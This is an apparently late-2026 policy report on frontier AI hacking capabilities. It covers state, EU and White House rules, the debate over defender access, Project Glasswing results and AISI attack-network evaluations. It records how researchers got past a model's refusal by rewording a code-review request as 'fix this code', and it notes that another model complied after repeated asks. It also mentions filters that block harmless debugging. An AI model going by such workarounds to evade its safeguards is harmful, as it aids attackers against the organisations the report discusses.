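Suppose Tarnbrook uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a successor to Large. On 10 April, the model completes a simulated attack on a company network. On 4 May, Tarnbrook gives it to 30 partners, some of them European, so they can look for flaws in their own software. On 15 June, it sells a version with cyber safeguards to the public. Tarnbrook earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's Code. Assume every law is fully in force.

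Before April, Tarnbrook must publish its plan and file its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations, so that notice is probably due months earlier.

In April, no state law requires Tarnbrook to tell anyone promptly about the test result. A successful test harms nobody, so it is not an incident. The result has legal consequences only through Tarnbrook's risk plan. If the plan commits Tarnbrook to keeping such a model off the open internet, it must do so from April, and all three attorneys general could seek a fine if it does not. If Tarnbrook assesses the danger of letting its own staff use the model, it sends the states a summary on the next reporting date, which on a quarterly schedule could be in July, after the public launch.

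The state laws require a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which includes giving it to a third party to use. They exempt deployments whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also exempts those meant mainly for researching it. Tarnbrook's partners are using the model to fix their own software, so the exemption should not apply and the report is due by 4 May. But Tarnbrook has a reason to call the programme an evaluation, because the report could then wait until June. That description would be hard to disprove, since the partners would presumably send some feedback on the model.

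The European deadline depends on the same question. If giving the model to European partners places it on the EU market, Tarnbrook must complete its full risk assessment two weeks earlier, by 20 April, which is ten days after the test. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development if the Commission questioned Project Glasswing. That reading seems generous for partners who use a model to secure the products they sell. If it is right, a developer could share the most dangerous version of its model with dozens of companies before the European assessment is due.

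Tarnbrook must publish a transparency report for the safeguarded version by 15 June. It can do this on launch day, since none of the states has a waiting period. In Europe, it must finish assessing this version by 1 June and can release it only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Commission could disagree and order Tarnbrook to restrict the model, but would have little time to do so before the launch.

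Tarnbrook might also find in June that its plan forbids the launch. Under all three state laws, a large developer that makes a material change to its plan has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Tarnbrook could apparently weaken the plan on 14 June, launch the next day and publish the new plan and its justification in mid-July. An attorney general might argue that the old plan stays in force until the new one is public, but the laws do not settle the point. An Illinois auditor would examine the episode after the launch, perhaps many months later.

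If a customer then gets past the safeguards in July and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day without injuring anyone, Tarnbrook has no duty to tell the states. The Code would probably require it to make a first report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is about a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four "layers of controls and audits".

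The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and prevent them from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord goes beyond California's and New York's laws by promising an outside auditor, and it covers training as well as deployment. It has no compute threshold, so it would apply to a model like Small. But it doesn't define severe harm, require companies to publish anything or set a deadline for reporting incidents. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a standard the company sets itself.

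On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for setting up the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

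The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. By the first deadline for the controls, companies need only have a process, and the promise about the board is just an aim. A company could meet every December deadline with a contract, a list of names and an announcement.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". It creates no penalties, no right to sue and no supervising agency, and a company can leave without giving a reason. According to its text, turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring compare the accord to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. They add that the accord's plan for companies to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

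The state laws could give some of these promises legal force indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its plan how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the accord's signatories say they will develop best practices together. If a company writes these into its published plan, California can fine it for ignoring them. The act also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could break that rule by falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, but not by admitting it had missed the date.

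### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

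The administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports both steps and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws.

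Political pressure has worked better, at least against a bill that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required public safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

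Congress could still override the states. The leading House bill would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but one of its sponsors now proposes to keep state laws that are more protective. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will control both chambers from January. This probably helps the states.

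California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's rule if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

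## The case for giving defenders wide access

Licences and published risk plans put duties on developers, but many security professionals are more concerned about which defenders can use the best models. They argue that a restriction mostly hurts defenders, because attackers can ignore the rule and switch to another model.

### The open letter of June 2026

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who now works at the AI security start-up Corridor, organised the best-known statement of this view. His group published its "Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections", addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, at freefable.org on 14 June, two days after the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and 126 when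 SC Media counted them the following week. At least 26 of the 126 were current or former heads of security.

The signatories asked the government to lift the order. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. They did not oppose all regulation, but they wanted future rules to rest on scientific evaluations and on the open and democratic process described earlier.

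Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, wrote that the letter's statements contradicted each other. They at least appear to, because if other models can do the same work, defenders lose little when the government takes one away. Stamos's account partly resolves this. He thinks the jailbreak unlocked only ordinary abilities, but that Fable 5 as a whole looked very promising for larger defensive jobs, such as automating the work of the teams that watch a company's network for intruders. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so nobody had had time to show how much better it was at those jobs.

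### Objections to this order

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, described what Amazon's researchers did. They asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

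A script that checks whether a patch works often has to trigger the flaw, so it can also be the start of an attack. Moussouris considers writing these scripts ordinary defensive work and thinks that removing a model's ability to do it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), though her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities.

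Stamos distinguished a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw is real, from a complete attack. He said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write proofs of concept for them. Mythos could search the whole of Linux or Firefox for hours and then write full working attacks, and Amazon did not claim to have got that from Fable 5. He also objected to the lack of a written standard, whereas when regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get it flying again.

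This argument is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which the order also covered. Stamos told Hendrix that he would accept written safety rules if officials enforced them only against the ability to create full, usable exploit chains. Mythos 5 has that ability, so the better objection to restricting it is that the order cut off vetted defenders.

### Objections to any restriction

Stamos expects open-weight models to make rules about models ineffective. He thinks freely available Chinese models will be far ahead of Mythos within a year, so he supports a rule on exploit chains only temporarily. He would rather regulate consumer products, such as chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves.

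Moussouris argues more generally that a country that over-controls a dual-use technology only weakens its own side. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says the danger comes from the bugs, not the models that find them. She would still keep some safeguards but remove the ones most likely to block defensive work.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, gives the fullest argument for openness in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He says defenders were losing long before AI, and that the testers his employers hired to break into their networks succeeded alarmingly often. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, he argues, AI should have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none. He thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do, because a company might eventually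 run a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer. Working out how to do that will take experiments by many kinds of people, including students and hobbyists, so he wants access to be as wide as possible. He accepts that evidence could one day justify locking down a model.

The missing surge is weaker evidence than Saxe suggests, because Anthropic had withheld its strongest hacking models from the public until that month. His argument also weakens the case for helping defenders find flaws. If attackers already have all the flaws they need, finding a few more makes little difference, and most of the benefit has to come from faster repair.

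Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-security company Veracode, signed the letter. He thereby endorsed its case against the June order and its request for minimal, evidence-based rules, but not necessarily what Stamos and Saxe say about restriction in general.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the problem is the general growth in AI capabilities, not any particular model. He assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind, so a ban can only "delay the problem for a short while" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Anthropic Fable saga proves we have opened AI Pandora’s box*, 2026). A Foreign Policy essay from 30 July, listed in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), has the summary "Attempts at control are futile."

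Even by Schneier's estimate, a ban might gain several months. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much software people can repair in the meantime.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

A flaw usually goes through four stages before users are safe, and a model speeds up some of them more than others.

| Stage | How a model helps defenders | How a model helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
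| Discovery: someone finds the flaw | Searches code faster than people can | Does the same search on the same public code |
| Disclosure: the finder tells the maintainer privately | Reproduces the flaw and drafts the report, though people still check it | Little, unless they find the same flaw themselves |
| Patch release: the maintainer publishes a fix | Drafts and tests the fix | Compares old and new code to locate the flaw, then writes an exploit |
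| Installation: each owner updates their systems | Helps with testing, but the owner still has to schedule the update | Attacks more of the owners who have not updated yet |

By convention, people who find a software flaw publish its details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The delay is meant to give owners time to update. Jeff Williams, founder of the software-security organisation OWASP, warned that "most organizations still remediate at human speed", according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026).

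Suppose a hospital installs patches 30 days after their release. The time it spends at risk from an exploit based on the patch is roughly:

days at risk = days to install the patch − days to write the exploit

If a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 20 days to work out an exploit by hand, the hospital is at risk for 10 days. If a model cuts the attacker's work to one day, the hospital is at risk for 29 days. Even if the hospital halved its installation time to 15 days, it would be at risk for 14 days, which is longer than before attackers had the model.

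Even when defenders find a flaw first and report it properly, owners who are slow to install the patch can be worse off for a while. Defenders should still look for flaws, because if an attacker finds one first, there is no patch and every owner stays at risk until somebody notices. Finding flaws first helps most when attackers would probably have found them anyway, which becomes more likely as more people get capable models.

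Stamos asks, but can't answer, whether software contains a limited number of flaws that defenders could eventually fix, or whether each better model will find many more. If the number is limited, a head start for defenders could bring lasting safety. If each model finds more, defenders and attackers will compete again every time, and fixing flaws quickly will matter more than having found the last batch first. Schneier and Barath Raghavan's April essay on Mythos is about preparing for the second case, with systems that people can test and patch continuously.

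### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders is the largest test so far of how much a better bug-finding tool helps them. The programme started with about 50 partners and then added around 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had patches in total, because it was withholding most details until users had time to update.

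Much more is public about a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The May figures are also Anthropic's, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| Open-source findings (Anthropic's own figures) | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
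|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The rate for the other 31,000 or so could be lower, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious. It also sent 3,225 of its reports, well over half, to maintainers without this outside check.

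In May, Anthropic said there were few patches partly because the 90-day period had barely begun. That period has since ended, but even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, fewer than 40 percent of those flaws would have a patch more than five months later. Meanwhile, the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The real backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic may miss unannounced patches and some reports will be false alarms. But several maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

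Anthropic also points out that a released patch may not be widely installed. Its figures therefore stop one stage before users become safer.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings when the project was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 202 fixed flaws and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard at the time. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Garrity also recalls that the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability. VulnCheck's chief executive signed the open letter, so these doubts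 do not come from a company that wants to keep such models from defenders.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data suspicious and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. The ledger addresses a small part of this complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash lets anyone check later that the company has not altered the details, but it does not show whether the flaw is real or serious.

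The best repair results came from organisations that own the code. Mozilla, for example, did not have to persuade anyone else to accept its fixes. Other companies used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own software. These results are good evidence for giving models to people who can change the code themselves, but much weaker evidence that those people need the most dangerous model, because Opus 4.7 was not the most dangerous model.

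### Lessons from encryption and intrusion software

Moussouris and Saxe both cite the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, so they generally shipped products abroad with keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for someone with many ordinary computers to try them all. Netscape made a browser with stronger encryption for Americans, but proving eligibility was a nuisance, so many of them used the weak version too.

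The government relaxed the rules in stages, and by 2000 companies could export most strong encryption. But the old rules still weakened security years later. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-grade encryption, which developers had never removed.

Like the encryption rules, the June order was about foreigners but left Americans with weaker tools. The comparison is otherwise poor. People who can't use a model are still protected when they install patches for the flaws it finds, whereas everyone with weak encryption in their browser was less safe. Encryption methods were also published mathematics that any good programmer abroad could turn into software, while Mythos 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The comparison is stronger for open-weight models, which spread about as easily as encryption software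 did.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, is a closer match. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", mainly to limit the sale of spyware to repressive governments. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the text for the United States, says the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. A researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The United States proposed rules based on this wording in 2015, but went back to negotiate after security companies objected. In 2017 the members exempted disclosure and incident response.

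Wassenaar shows how easily officials can restrict defenders by accident and how long the mistake takes to correct. But the members narrowed the control rather than dropping it, so the episode is a better argument for careful drafting than for having no restrictions. Even the exemptions would be hard to copy for AI models, because a request to a model can look the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal, while a researcher reporting a flaw is easy to recognise. An exemption for defenders needs some way to check who they are.

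Saxe adds that people raised the same fears about Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits for testing networks, and that supporters of openness won the argument each time. Metasploit's users mostly needed some skill to carry out an attack, whereas the main worry about the newest models is that they supply that skill.

### Selective access and the people it leaves out

Anthropic responds to calls for open release by arguing that choosing who gets a model first gives defenders an advantage over attackers. In May, it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Its first partners maintain software that billions of people rely on, so each fix protects many people beyond the partner itself. The backlog of patches strengthens Anthropic's argument, because another thousand people looking for flaws in the same open-source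 programs would mostly send more reports to volunteers who can't keep up.

Supporters of wide access respond that the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos are a tiny fraction of the defenders. Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify for it. Cost keeps out others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says Mythos requires approval and "a hefty wallet", and Stamos said that Palo Alto Networks had spent about a million dollars running it on its own code. Organisations without access were supposed to have Fable 5 instead. But when Fable 5 returned in July, its stricter filters blocked more harmless requests and sent some ordinary debugging work to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Luta Security complained.

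Open-source maintainers have a different problem, which is mainly a lack of time. Many receive Anthropic's reports without having Mythos to help with the repairs. Anthropic has begun to address this through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers sort through bug reports. The White House launched its clearinghouse in July to help decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, according to Moussouris in *Insights*.

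Allies have the strongest complaint about the June order. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* points out that many of the developers who keep software secure are not US citizens. An American hospital may depend on a patch from a volunteer in Germany, so a rule that excludes foreigners can leave Americans less safe. Glasswing's expansion to other countries helped, but the order showed that the US government could end foreign partners' access overnight.

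These are good objections to how Anthropic and the government have chosen defenders, but they can be met without open release. A better scheme could admit anyone who maintains widely used software, regardless of nationality, after checking their identity, and could pay for their use of the model and some of their time. The people running it would still have to find the obscure volunteers who need access, and every extra user would add another account that a criminal could steal.

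Wider access wouldn't help a hospital that takes a month to install a patch. In an August letter on cyber defence, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). CEPA goes further than asking for access and argues that the United States will need to require the use of AI tools for software and network security.

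## Will several developers build such models, and how soon?

In August, AI companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, assuming that rivals, and eventually criminals, would soon have models like Mythos. They were right about rivals, because OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Criminals who want a model without safeguards have to wait for an open-weight one. The best estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months at hacking. That estimate is based on only two open-weight models, both of which matched closed models older than Mythos.

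### Why the ability spreads

A developer can produce a hacking model without setting out to. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in cases its author never considered, and keep trying for hours after its first ideas fail. Programmers want models with the same abilities for debugging. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the hacking skills it first saw in Mythos as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder. Anthropic likewise says it gave Mythos no specialised training in hacking.

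The institute's measurements support this too. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. METR, a research non-profit, measures general software work in a similar way, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if hacking improves along with coding, though they don't prove a common cause.

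By November 2026, hacking ability had reached a model sold for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as an efficient general assistant and lists it at a quarter of the price of the flagship, Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk.

The leading developers also use similar methods. They train large models on text and code, reward them for solving practice problems, and buy or rent chips from a few suppliers, mainly Nvidia. They keep the details secret, so the evidence that similar methods produce similar abilities is mostly indirect. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI concluded that the recent gains extended beyond a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

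Demand from buyers gives developers another reason to keep building these models. Chichester, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. AISI tried the models on its own research platform, as it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Some buyers want them for attack as well. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos, possibly for offensive operations. But the largest market is probably for coding, and a developer that serves it will improve its model's hacking ability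 even if no customer asks for it.

A developer that falls behind can gain some of a stronger model's ability by training on its answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is so far behind the best American models at writing exploits. That would make sense because models with strong safeguards rarely write exploits for the public, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from. This is still a guess, but if it is right, safeguards slow down developers who copy a model as well as criminals.

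Theft would be quicker, because stolen weights work as soon as the thief has the machines to run them. The public evidence for theft is mostly suspicion, such as Wiblin's suspicion about the Chinese government. An article in Business Standard points out that American restrictions work only if the technology does not leak and nobody copies it, and calls these "fairly stringent assumptions".

### The 32-step network

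AISI's best-known test of a complete attack is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens.

| Model | Results published | Attempts that finished | Average steps |
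|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the next two from AISI's May update. The last row comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the network, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

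Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score 3 and 6, but enough to show that OpenAI had a model capable of the whole attack by May, when Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview from the public. The newer Mythos Preview still had a clear lead on a second network, which simulates an industrial control system. It finished that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that no other model had ever finished it.

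The test network is an easy target because AISI deliberately built a route through it, nobody defends it, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, though many companies fit that description.

### "Critical" models and a harder network

On OpenAI's own cyber risk scale, a model is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In August it said it could not rule out "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra, and it rated Astra "Critical" when it released the model in September.

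According to OpenAI figures reported in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during testing. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both parts of OpenAI's definition require success against hardened systems, so the September rating looks partly precautionary.

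Better evidence came on 1 December. AISI had spent five months building a harder test network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no route through it planted for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so its models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in about two months.

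The test had several weaknesses, most of which are listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Nobody was monitoring the network, one of Windows's main password protections was off, and the software lacked the newest patches. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because a better harness or a human guide might improve the models' performance.

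AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so they show little about whether OpenAI's rivals have caught up. AISI plans to test other companies' models.

There is much less evidence about Google and Meta. Google gave officials a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July, so it is clearly working on the ability, but that doesn't establish how well the model would do on AISI's networks. Meta attended the August briefings on the government's testing framework and signed the White House accord, but neither fact shows how well its models can hack. Given how the ability seems to arise, it would be surprising if either company stayed far behind at hacking while keeping up at coding. This is an inference that testing could confirm or refute.

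Even if several closed models become equally capable, safeguards can still make it hard for an ordinary attacker to hack with any of them. The public version of Astra has safeguards, and OpenAI reports that it refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Separate discoveries in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on 5 December that, in the autumn of 2026, their researchers had separately found related weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. In their joint statement, the companies say that they reported the problem to the US government and that it isn't an immediate threat to the public.

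The government had already hinted at this on 2 December, when the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in current use, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story on WPXI. The NSA and two other offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", an assessment the White House repeated the next day, as CNA reports. Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call to move quickly to newer, "post-quantum" encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic now aim to move their systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

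Neither company has published its methods or said which systems are weak. According to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI's sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had seen a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are the two main families of mathematics behind the keys and signatures that websites use. His advice is a precaution and doesn't establish that either is broken.

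Anthropic's earlier cryptographic research is easier to assess. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but by December the companies were talking about cryptography that people rely on every day.

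The December statement is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are close to each other at the top of the field. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had found the same weaknesses in the same month, but the statement doesn't specify either, and they are deliberately keeping their discovery timelines secret. The statement also includes the argument, convenient for both companies, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two separate discoveries make that claim more plausible, but both were made by American companies with enormous computing resources, so they are weaker evidence about what a foreign government or a small laboratory could find.

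### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how far two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lag behind closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each, it then found the closed model with the most similar scores and counted the months between the two releases.

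GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. For most of 2025, similar comparisons gave lags of six to ten months.

The headline range of four to seven months understates DeepSeek's lag at carrying out a whole attack, which was longer than seven months. On the 32-step network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. The institute trusts the comparison on networks less, because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

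The institute also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it didn't tune the harness for them. More importantly, its method measures how long open models took to match older closed ones. It cannot predict how soon an open model will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest the institute had ever seen.

Kimi K3 provides the first partial evidence of how soon other developers will build such models. Moonshot released it on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network, which no model before Mythos had finished, in one of ten attempts. By that measure, it was just over three months behind Mythos. But it averaged 17 steps, much closer to the 16 of Opus 4.6 than to the 22 of the first Mythos Preview, which suggests it was about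 five months behind Opus 4.6, an older model. Kimi K3 had clearly not caught up with Mythos, and UK AISI and CAISI rated it well below the best closed models of July.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in skill when the leaders are improving quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55 percent as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 percent as long.

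Open models partly make up for this by being cheap. AISI estimated the cost of a full run on a network at $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

In December, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, predicted that open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's would probably appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He based this on a lag of four to six months, a figure he attributed to AISI. Counting from Astra's release in September, that lag gives January to March 2027, so "during 2027" allows for a longer delay.

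Developers could also stop publishing their strongest models. According to Business Standard, China's commerce ministry has met with large technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models. Such limits would keep the models' weights from criminals in other countries for longer, but the Chinese government would presumably still have them.

### Do small models already match Mythos?

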